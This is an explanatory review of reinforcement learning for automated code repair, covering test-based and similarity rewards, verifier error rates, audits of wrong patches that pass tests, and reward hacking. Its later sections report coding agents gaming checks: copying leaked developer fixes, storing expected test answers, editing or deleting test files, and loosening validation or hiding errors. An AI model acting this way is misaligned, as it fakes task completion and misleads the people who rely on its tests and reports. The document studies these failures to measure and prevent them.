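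The results in the last column of the table have a different cause. Often only one test used the feature that contained the bug, so the search could pass the tests by removing the feature. In libtiff, a safety check rejected valid input, and the patches deleted the check, which reopened an old security hole. Another set of patches left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

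Qi and colleagues built Kali to test how well deletion alone could repair bugs. It can only remove code or force a branch to always go the same way. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, in both cases at least as many as any of the other systems.

Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each incorrect patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two bugs, all incorrect. After they added tests for those two bugs, it found no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg's limited edits could rarely produce a correct fix. A language model can write any patch, so it could still find a correct one after tests reject the incorrect ones.

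GenProg's scoring also explains why repair projects tend to use all-or-nothing rewards. GenProg ranked candidates by the number of tests they passed, but most of the bugs made only one test fail. If a bug breaks one of a project's 100 tests, a fractional reward would give the unchanged program 0.99 and a correct patch 1. A patch that fixes the bug but makes two other tests fail would score lower than no patch.

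### Training with test results: the DeepSWE model

SWE-Gym, an early open training environment for software agents, contains 2,438 tasks from GitHub issues, each with runnable tests. Its models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on examples that included output from stronger commercial models. R2E-Gym (2025) is larger and uses synthetic data to create more tasks. Its models also learned from stronger ones.

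Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a model that the company and the Agentica project trained from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning alone. They used 4,500 tasks from the R2E-Gym environment, where the model could run shell commands, search the code, edit files and declare that it had finished. They evaluated the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that human reviewers have checked. None of the training tasks came from projects in that benchmark.

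The reward was 1 if the final patch passed a selection of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The official evaluation allows 30 minutes, so the shorter limit saved time but risked rejecting correct patches whose tests ran slowly. The training method was a variant of GRPO with eight attempts per task, no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. It computed the update only on text the model wrote, excluding tool output.

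The trainers also excluded every attempt that reached its limit on time, steps or text length, even if its patch passed the tests. An agent can reach a working patch by luck and then keep editing unrelated files instead of stopping. Rewarding that attempt would reinforce the unrelated edits along with the fix. In Together AI's experiments, the exclusion prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward.

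Over 200 training steps, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the model solved in one attempt rose from 23% to 42.2%. With 16 attempts per issue, it solved 71.0% of issues at least once. When other models wrote tests and judged the 16 patches to choose one, the chosen patch was correct for 59% of issues, so the selection missed a correct patch on about 12% of issues.

The results depended heavily on the choice of tasks. The same team saw little improvement when it trained on SWE-Gym or SWE-smith, where the model often failed every attempt at a task. A stronger starting model might solve enough of these tasks to learn from them.

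### Training without running the code: SWE-RL

Running tests for a large project is slow, and most projects in GitHub's history are hard to run at all. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by comparing the model's patch with the reference fix. They collected about 11 million pull requests and selected those that fixed a reported bug. The model received the issue and the full contents of the relevant files, and wrote a patch. The reward was −1 if the patch had the wrong format, and otherwise a similarity score between 0 and 1 from a standard Python function.

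That function finds matching stretches of text and divides twice their total length by the combined length of the two texts. Suppose a reference fix contains the line `if n >= limit:`. A patch with `if n > limit:` is wrong when the two numbers are equal, but 13 of its characters match, so the line scores 2 × 13 / (13 + 14), or 0.96. A patch with `if not n < limit:` behaves correctly for ordinary numbers but scores only 2 × 12 / (17 + 14), or 0.77. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that comparing text this way may discourage the model from exploring different but equivalent solutions.

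Even so, the training improved repair, which Wei and colleagues measured separately by giving each model the files that needed changing and asking for one patch. The starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, solved 5.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the trained model solved 34.8%. Much of that gain came from learning the output format, which the starting model got right only 12.2% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning taught the format equally well and reached 29.6%, so a fairer estimate of reinforcement learning's contribution is about five percentage points.

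A stricter reward, which was 1 for an exact match with the reference fix and 0 otherwise, worked less well. Its average was still close to zero at the end of training because developers can write the same repair in many ways. With the similarity score, the model could learn even from patches that didn't match exactly.

SWE-RL's headline score on SWE-bench Verified is 41.0%, achieved by generating 500 patches for each issue and choosing one with the help of tests that the model also writes. With 20 patches per issue, it scored 33.6%. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, warn that results under one benchmark name often differ in the starting model, the number of attempts and how much the system is told about the bug's location. The table separates single-attempt results from those where one patch was selected from several.

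| System | Training signal | One attempt | One patch selected from several |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym's agent, 32B | Examples from stronger models | 34.4% | 51% |
| SWE-RL, 70B | Similarity to the reference fix | not given | 33.6% from 20; 41.0% from 500 |
| DeepSWE model, 32B | All-or-nothing test result | 42.2% | 59% from 16 |

The DeepSWE model did better with fewer attempts, but it also started from a newer model and could run code while it worked, so we can't tell from these results how much of its lead came from the reward. The known flaw in similarity is a stronger reason to use tests than these results are. A reason to use similarity instead is that a lot of code is hard to run.

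Masud and colleagues describe two other ways to supplement a sparse test result. RePair trains a critic on signals from running the code, much as CodeRL did for short programs. Repair-R1 rewards the model for writing tests that expose the bug, as well as for its repair and output format. Such tests are also useful outside training, and SWE-RL used them to choose among its patches.

### A large training run: MiMo-V2.6

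By late 2026, companies were running this kind of training at a much larger scale. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion parameters, and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Each update used about 25,000 attempts, 16 at each of 1,568 tasks. Programming made up 68% of the tasks, and the rest included office work, visual design and security.

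The coding tasks came from pull requests and other sources, such as requests by Xiaomi's employees. Before training, an agent attempted each task four times, and a second agent looked for cases where its own judgment of a patch disagreed with the tests. Those disagreements pointed to tests that were too weak or too strict.

Xiaomi measured progress on the DeepSWE benchmark, which the company Datacurve created in 2026 and which is unrelated to the 2025 DeepSWE model. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 113 long tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects. Each task has a hand-written verifier that checks what the program does, not how the code does it. The solutions never became part of the public projects, so a model can't have learned them from there.

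During training, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's average score over three attempts per task rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and Flash's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. In a separate experiment, the model's average score also rose, from about 50% to 66%, on three harnesses it had not trained with. A harness is the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions, so the model is unlikely to have learned only how to work with one set of tools.

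Xiaomi also released a 9-billion-parameter model whose results help separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of earlier training. Supervised fine-tuning on output from larger models raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues, from 32.0% to 44.6%. Reinforcement learning on about 3,000 coding tasks then raised it to 47.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, reinforcement learning produced the larger gain, 5.1 points compared with 1.1 from fine-tuning.

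### Ranking the patches that pass

Test results can't distinguish a careful repair from a messy one if both pass. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present Xiaomi's main remedy in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*. After all 16 attempts at a task have finished, a grading agent examines them together, with access to the code, the patches and the test results, and can run further checks. It then ranks the patches that passed by five criteria: whether the approach suits the problem, how precisely the patch implements it, whether the patch changes only what is necessary, whether it has side effects, and whether it matches the style of the surrounding code.

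The ranking determines how the passing attempts share their positive advantage. Suppose four of eight attempts pass. Without division by the standard deviation, each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and each failing one −0.5. The grader's ranking gives each passing attempt a weight between 0 and 1, say 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying the advantages by these weights gives +0.5, +0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, which sum to 1.5, while the failing attempts' advantages still sum to −2. The update would then discourage failures more than it encourages successes. Dong and colleagues found that training this way was unstable and that attempts quickly grew longer.

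They therefore scale the four positive values back up to a sum of 2, giving about +0.67, +0.67, +0.40 and +0.27. This shifts advantage from the worse passing patches to the better ones, and the failing attempts keep their original advantages. In the large run, Xiaomi also capped the scaling factor to keep any single advantage from growing too large.

This method needs both passes and failures in a group. For some tasks that the model usually solves, Xiaomi uses another method. An agent studies earlier attempts at each task and writes a list of criteria for it, and a grader scores each new attempt against that list during training. The reward is the test result multiplied by two scores, one for the solution and one for how the model reached it. As in Fan and colleagues' method for short programs, quality counts only if the tests pass, and a group in which every attempt passes can still produce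 an update.

Xiaomi trained Flash on code with and without the online ranking. Without it, attempts grew so long that more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving steadily. With it, the pass rate kept rising through step 52 and attempts grew longer only slowly. A separate review found that models trained without the ranking increasingly hid errors, loosened validation checks and added code for situations that might never arise. Those habits resemble the patches that Qi and colleagues found in 2015 and suggest that training to pass tests still encourages models to weaken a program's safeguards.

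The ranking reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. A wrong patch that passes the tests can receive a low weight, but never zero, so training still makes the patch more likely. The grader's judgment is also only a proxy for patch quality, and its mistakes could favor patches that look tidy over patches that work better. The grader is an earlier version of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which replaced Claude Opus 5 as the grader because it took about 600 seconds to grade a group instead of 2,000.

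### Keeping the published fix out of reach

Tasks from real projects often have public answers, unlike invented problems. An agent that finds the developers' fix can copy it and pass every test without diagnosing the bug. *MiMo-V2.6* identifies this copying as a recurring form of reward hacking in repair tasks and describes defenses at several stages.

Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi trained the model on examples in which it recognizes such a shortcut and returns to the task. Xiaomi also restricted network access and removed later project history and leftover files that could reveal the fix. A dedicated agent then searched each environment for loopholes. Xiaomi closed the ones it found and repeated the search until the agent found no more. During training, Xiaomi regularly checked for new shortcuts, and the groupwise grader changed the reward to 0 when it confirmed that an attempt had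 relied on a leaked or outside answer.

Confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run. The true rate could be higher, because the figure includes only the hacking that the reviewers and the grader recognized. The repeated searches are still a valuable precaution, since they found many routes that Xiaomi had not seen in training and that its earlier cleanup had missed.

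## Tests that accept wrong programs

A model can earn the reward with a wrong program if the tests never run it on an input where it fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, found that the errors unit tests make are mostly false positives like this. Checkers of mathematical answers mostly make the opposite error, false negatives, such as rejecting 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2.

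### How error rates change the expected reward

Let FP be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong program, and FN the probability that it rejects a correct one. Suppose the policy writes a correct program with probability p. It earns a reward of 1 if it writes a correct program and the verifier accepts it, which has probability p(1 − FN), or if it writes a wrong program and the verifier accepts that, which has probability (1 − p)FP. Adding these gives the expected reward:

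FP + (1 − FP − FN)p

If tests accept 20% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones, and each accepted program earns a reward of 1 and each rejected program 0, then a policy that writes a correct program with probability p has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.7p. When p rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the expected reward rises from 0.375 to 0.55. That increase is 30% smaller than it would be with perfect tests, but the reward still rises as the policy improves.

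A verifier can be quite inaccurate and still push training in the right direction, because the expected reward rises with correctness as long as the false positive rate (FP) and false negative rate (FN) sum to less than 1. If they sum to exactly 1, the expected reward is the same however often the policy is right. Above 1, wrong programs receive a higher reward on average than correct ones.

GRPO's comparisons depend on the same quantity. A correct program earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so their average rewards differ by 1 − FP − FN. Subtracting the group's mean from both doesn't change that difference. Gupta and Joshi note that this is exact only if the trainer doesn't also divide by the standard deviation, which would add another factor.

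The derivation also assumes that every wrong program has the same chance of passing and that this chance stays constant during training. This holds for random errors, whose probability depends only on whether a program is correct.

### Training with random errors

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of GRPO based on Youden's index, 1 − FP − FN, where FP and FN are the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. In the model, if the index is positive, the policy's wrong answers eventually die out, and verifier errors only slow this down. An index of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. At zero the policy drifts without improving, and below zero it gets worse until it is always wrong.

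They tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the test results. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its single-attempt success rate after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Youden's index | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
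| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted. The claim that errors only slow learning has weaker support, because every run with errors ended below the clean run and training stopped before the curves leveled off. With a fixed computing budget, slower learning also means a worse model.

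False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same index of 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for how fast a policy approaches perfection, but that formula predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives, the opposite of what happened. A simpler explanation may be the model's starting success rate of 12.8%. At that rate, a verifier whose only error is rejecting 70% of correct programs rewards about 4% of all programs, and all of those are correct. A verifier whose only error is accepting 70% of incorrect programs rewards about 74% of all programs, and only about one in six of those is correct.

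Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training could tolerate many errors that invert every test result for a whole group of programs. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, the average reward on 90 validation problems was 0.890 without errors. It fell by less than one percentage point when up to 20% of groups had inverted results, by about two points at 30%, and by much more from 40% on. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

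Inverting the test results for a whole group of programs reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average update is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of its proper size, ignoring clipping. Errors that affect only some programs change how the programs in a group compare with one another, and they did more harm at the same 10% rate. The best validation reward was 0.900 without errors and 0.891 with whole-group inversions. It was 0.864 when the trainer inverted all the results of individual programs, and 0.854 when it flipped individual test results. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

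The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on a benchmark with clean rewards and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Youden's index was 0.4 for the Llama model, so Rad and colleagues' theory would predict only slower learning.

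Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best validation reward was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704, and the judge's scores kept rising while the real test results got worse. There was only one run with each judge, and the cause of the decline is unknown. The policy may have learned to write more of the programs that the small judge wrongly accepted, since a judge's mistakes depend on what it reads.

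### Errors that repeat

In the experiments with flipped results, the trainer drew new errors each time, so a wrong program that earned a reward once could fail the next time. An ordinary test suite normally gives a program the same result on every run, so if it accepts a wrong program, it will keep accepting it.

In the median task, two of eight programs pass the tests, but one of them is wrong for lists of even length. Both get an advantage of +0.75 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The verifier accepts one of the seven wrong programs and rejects no correct ones, so FP is 1/7, FN is 0, and Youden's index is about 0.86, which looks safe.

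If the errors were random with a false positive rate of 1/7, any given wrong program would pass one time in seven. Over many attempts, the faulty median program would receive an average reward of about 0.14 and the correct one would receive 1, so training would gradually eliminate the faulty one. But the test suite is the same on every attempt, and both programs receive 1 every time.

Suppose training removes the six kinds of program that the tests reject, and the policy now writes only the two kinds they accept, one correct and one wrong, in equal numbers. Every attempt passes, so learning stops, even though half the programs are wrong. The tests accept the only kind of wrong program left, so the false-positive rate (FP) is now 1 and the index is 0. FP changed from its starting value because it depends on the policy as well as the tests, and training changed the policy.

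The outcome could be worse than an even split. In Rad and colleagues' model, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever kind of correct solution the policy produced most often at the start. Since the faulty program earns the same reward as a correct one, training would favor the faulty program if it was more common at the start.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier's error systematic if it depends on the question or the content of the answer. To study such errors, they trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, where they could always check the true answer, and built specific faults into the verifier. With an accurate verifier, both models improved from about 20% correct to 90%.

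Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. A policy can work around a false negative like this if there is another way to give a correct answer, but not if the verifier rejects every answer to a certain type of question.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. One verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with them reached accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 85.6% for an accurate verifier. The model rewarded for "Certainly" mostly added the word to its usual working, and its progress stalled because nearly every answer earned the reward. The model rewarded for "python" began writing imitation code followed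 by made-up output, and it lost the ability to do the sums.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by taking the starting model's answers that contain a given phrase and averaging the advantages those answers would have had under an accurate verifier. If the phrase is common and its average is negative, rewarding it leads to collapse. If the average is positive, learning tends to stall below the level reached with an accurate verifier. A rare phrase with a negative average usually fades before it can affect training.

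The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the true value, then halved that range to cover only one side. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it ended worse, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

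Using an accurate verifier every tenth step mostly prevented stalling, but preventing collapse required using it every second step.

These are invented faults in an arithmetic checker, and each one applies to every question, but the gaps in a real test suite are usually specific to one task. For example, the faulty median program earns no reward on a task about dates.

### Wrong patches that pass real tests

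In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often real test suites accept wrong patches by having language models search for such patches in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 each task's issue, its fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and asked it to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran 127 of these patches, and 25 passed, across 14 tasks.

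A patch that passes may be a real fix, so Rajan compared each one with the reference fix, first by checking whether the text matched. Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote a script for each task that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both versions. On three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed were the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it. On the other 11, which make up 22.4% of all 49 tasks, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix.

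The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found such patches on 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. When Rajan hid the reference fix from the model, it found them on 32.0%, and 31% of its passing patches still matched the reference fix. An audit that counted every passing patch as wrong would therefore overstate the problem. Rajan's first version, from June 2026, reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, and the November version lowered this to 22.4% after adding the comparison with the reference fix.

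These percentages depend on how hard and how well a model searches for wrong patches, so they don't show how often a policy trying to fix the bug would write one. A patch that behaves differently may also be a valid alternative. If we count only tasks where the difference appears on an input the issue describes, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

Rajan also examined patches that had already been used as training data, which are better evidence of what tests reward in practice. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 trajectories (complete records of an agent's attempts), which its developers used to fine-tune the open agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. This was supervised training, but the developers kept only attempts whose patches passed the tests, so the tests had the same role as a reward.

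Rajan set aside patches whose text matched the reference fix, then ran one patch from each of 873 tasks alongside that task's reference fix. Of these patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and classified 60 (6.9% of the 873) as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless because they differed in ways such as ordering or formatting, and 18 as unclear. Fifteen of the harmless patches followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

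The wrong fixes include an authentication endpoint that no longer requires a secure connection and a registry that loads only 400 of the 589 components it should. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the patches without seeing the earlier verdicts. It agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and marked 32 more as wrong. Both reviews therefore rejected 6.4% of the patches, and at least one rejected 10.5%.

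The same kind of check found lower rates of wrong fixes in two other public training sets, 5.4% in attempts from R2E-Gym and 2.3% in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. Two of the nine wrong fixes in NVIDIA's data passed because the tests covered only parts of the pull request that were unrelated to the issue.

Newer benchmarks have similar gaps. Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, even though the maintainers had spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks. In DeepSWE, it found them on 9 of 112 tasks. Wrong patches were much rarer in ordinary use, where Rajan's review confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five leading models as wrong, or 0.9%.

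No person labeled the patches in the training data, which is the main weakness of those results. Claude models wrote the comparison scripts and did every review, so the scripts and reviews may share blind spots. A script with a dozen inputs can also miss a difference. The search on SWE-bench Verified has somewhat better support because a person also read the passing patches from Sonnet 4. However, its 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

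### Adding tests to close the gaps

To catch the wrong patches, Rajan had Sonnet 4 write new tests and ran each one on the reference fix, which should pass. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Some of those imported code from the wrong place or repeated an argument, and others expected the opposite of the documented behavior.

Adding such a test to the reward would replace a false positive with a false negative. If no patch can pass the test, the model learns nothing from the task. The same benchmark already has overly strict tests. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions.

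Asking another model to check the new tests didn't solve the problem. A model judge predicted that a test would block a wrong patch in 61 cases that Rajan could check by running the code, and it was right in 31. In one set of repairs, the judge classified seven of eight tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

The repairs worked much better when Rajan kept only tests that passed on the reference fix and failed on the wrong patch. This is the before-and-after check used to build repair tasks, with a wrong patch in place of the original bug. A wider search of the SWE-smith data brought the number of wrong patches to 324, and this method produced a working test for 290 of them. Each test rejects one known wrong patch, but other wrong patches may still pass.

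### Training on loose and strict tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on short Python problems to see what effect these gaps have, which Rajan did not do. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison and the rule for judging it before collecting the results.

Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP tasks. The first version's reward came from the original tests, about three per task. For the second, Zhang replaced these with about 105 extra tests per task, which the EvalPlus project had generated automatically. Both versions used the same settings, amount of computing and five random seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang then used extra tests to score both versions on 292 held-out tasks.

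The model trained on the extra tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of −0.42 to +0.74. The interval is below the limit of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance, but that limit was generous because training itself added only about two points. The experiment rules out a large loss from leaving out the extra tests, but not a meaningful one, since the top of the interval is about a third of the gain from training.

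The choice of tests had a much larger effect on the training reward, which was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these and concluded that 47.57% had real bugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.4% to 60.5%.

Most of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests. One task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a text. EvalPlus had generated the expected answers by running a buggy reference solution, so the expected answer for "Aaa" is 0 instead of 1. Of that task's 102 extra tests, 48 have the wrong expected answer. Other extra tests used inputs that the task doesn't allow, or took so long to run that a correct but slow program failed.

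Zhang's estimate of the share with real bugs fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as the review found more of these problems. Counting every program that failed a stricter suite would have overstated the number of wrong ones.

Zhang could also predict which tasks would produce wrong rewards. Before training, Zhang had the starting model write 16 programs for each task and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. On tasks where this check found a problem, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the remaining tasks. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the wrong rewards.

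### Does training on loose tests make models worse?

Training on loose tests could make a model worse by rewarding errors, but only if several conditions hold. The tests must accept wrong programs, and the policy must write such programs and be rewarded for them. The rewards must then make those errors more common, and the errors must carry over to new tasks.

Both studies support the claim that tests accept wrong programs, and Zhang shows that a policy receives rewards for them in training. If 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests and about half of those had real bugs, about 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra ones. The extra tests were at fault for some of those failures, but in the rest of these groups all the positive advantage went to wrong code.

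Training seems to have preserved existing errors more than it taught new ones. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear upward trend. Correct and wrong programs that pass get the same advantage, so the update should not favor the wrong ones. The untrained models already produced most of the same characteristic wrong outputs.

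The kind of error also matters. In the arithmetic experiments, a single word earned a reward on every question, so the policy could learn to use it everywhere. Zhang found no such pattern. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 programs with real bugs were different. A gap in one task's tests gives the policy little it can reuse on another task.

The evidence that errors carry over to new tasks is also weak. The overall difference on held-out tasks was 0.20 points. In an unplanned analysis, Zhang found a larger difference of 1.60 points on held-out tasks whose original tests were weak. But a second model, deepseek-coder-1.3b, showed a difference of 1.39 points in the opposite direction.

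A bad verifier can limit how much a model improves without making it worse than it was before training. Both versions of Zhang's model improved on the starting model, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts for a verifier that is right more often than chance. The model that Plesner and colleagues trained with the poor 4-billion-parameter judge rose from 0.487 to 0.652, though it scored far higher when trained with real tests.

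Zhang's results apply to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 400 training steps and short functions. The main training results were similar for deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B. Runs of 800 steps also showed no growth in the errors, although the test on the Llama model could have missed a moderate increase. There are signs that larger runs may behave differently. Xiaomi's review found habits, such as hiding errors, that a model can reuse across tasks. Rajan also cites *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which strengthened the tests in three sets of repair tasks and reported gains from training. A larger model that works on whole repositories has more ways to pass a weak test, and Zhang's experiment does not rule out that such a model would learn to use them.

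## Reward hacking in coding tasks

Most of the wrong programs in the last section earned a reward because the tests missed their errors. A program can also pass by targeting the tests, for example by storing the expected outputs and returning them instead of computing them. Reward hacking means getting reward by exploiting the verifier or its surroundings without doing the task. The term describes a policy's behavior, so it applies whether or not the model has anything like an intention to cheat.

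### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave the idea a formal version in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare a true reward, which measures what people want, with the proxy that training uses. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. If J is a policy's average reward, this means that there are two policies, π and π′, with

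J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Suppose that in the median task, the true reward is 1 for a function that is correct for every list, and the proxy reward is 1 for a function that passes tests containing only odd-length lists. Policy A writes a correct function half the time and a function that crashes the other half, so it averages 0.5 on both rewards. Policy B writes a correct function 40% of the time and otherwise writes one that is correct only for odd-length lists, so it averages 1.0 on the proxy reward and 0.4 on the true reward. These tests are hackable because moving from A to B doubles the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

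The same construction works for any test suite that accepts even one wrong program, as long as the policy can also write a correct program and one that fails the tests. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can mix behaviors in any proportion, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

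This proves that a harmful policy change exists, but not that training will produce it. Policy A could also improve by crashing less and writing the correct function more often, which would raise both rewards. The formal definition also covers ordinary gaps in the tests, since the function that fails on even lengths isn't tailored to the tests.

### Honest mistakes, overfitting and hacks

A function that works only for lists of odd length is an honest mistake, because it was written to do the whole task but contains an error that the tests miss. An agent can also overfit to the visible tests, to varying degrees. If it adds an exception each time a test fails, the resulting function may handle every tested list and few others. A hack passes because of some feature of the check, as when a function looks up the tested lists in a stored table.

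One way to tell these apart is to run the code on different tests that are equally valid for the same specification. The lookup table would fail nearly all of them, the honest mistake would fail only those with even-length lists, and the overfitted function could fail any number in between.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) put part of this middle ground in its own category in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for reward hacking. They count stored answers and altered test files as reward hacking, but not heuristic solutions. For example, a program might solve small inputs properly and return 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right. A programmer who can't solve the problem might submit the same program as a best effort.

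*The Verification Horizon* counts a false positive as hacking only when the agent actively exploits something, such as leaked information, and attributes ordinary false positives to weak tests. Applying this rule requires a record of the agent's actions, because the final patch may look the same in both cases.

### Hard cases

If an agent finds the developers' own fix on the internet and submits it, whether this is reward hacking depends on whether the goal includes how the agent reached the fix. If the goal is only a working project, the proxy and the true reward agree because the patch is correct, and a user would probably be pleased. During training, however, the trainers want a model that can repair bugs nobody has fixed yet, and rewarding the copied patch teaches the model to look for existing fixes.

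A special case in the code can be reasonable or a hack. If the median task doesn't mention empty lists and a test expects 0 for one, a rule for empty lists is a reasonable way to fill the gap in the specification. A rule that returns 2.5 only for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 is a hack, even though 2.5 is the right answer, because it covers no other list.

Hacking is harder to judge when a task's tests accept only one of several valid answers. Gabor and colleagues found that nine of 154 problems had this fault or had tests that violated the problem statement. In some of them, the accepted answer is arbitrary, so a program can hardly pass without hard-coding it. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what should count as hacking in many of these problems.

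An agent can also tamper with tests without gaining anything. In one run, Google's Gemini changed the test script, but its program was correct and also passed the original script. Gabor and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but it doesn't meet the definition used here because the program did the task. A developer would still want to know that the agent edits tests.

### What agents do

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) sorts the observed hacks into four kinds. An agent may change the tests, write code that recognizes the tested inputs, interfere with the comparison between its result and the expected value, or keep a record between calls so that the same input gets different answers. Agents working in a whole repository can also alter the software that runs the tests, search the project's history, or look for a published solution. If the reward is for speed,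 they can interfere with the timing too, as the next section describes.

Models differ in the kinds of hacks they use. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four kinds in more than 14% of their hacks, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of theirs. Making the test files read-only therefore worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, but it left the other three kinds possible.

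### Measuring hacking with tests the agent can't see

EvilGenie gives an agent a hard programming problem and a directory containing the test cases and the script that runs them, all of which it can read and change. Gabor and colleagues withhold 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and treat a program as suspect if it passes the visible tests but fails a withheld one. Language models also judge each program, and an automatic check looks for changes to the test files. A person then reviews the flagged cases.

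The table shows results on the 145 problems with fair tests for three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, right answer | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest attempt, wrong answer | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
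| Stored test answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

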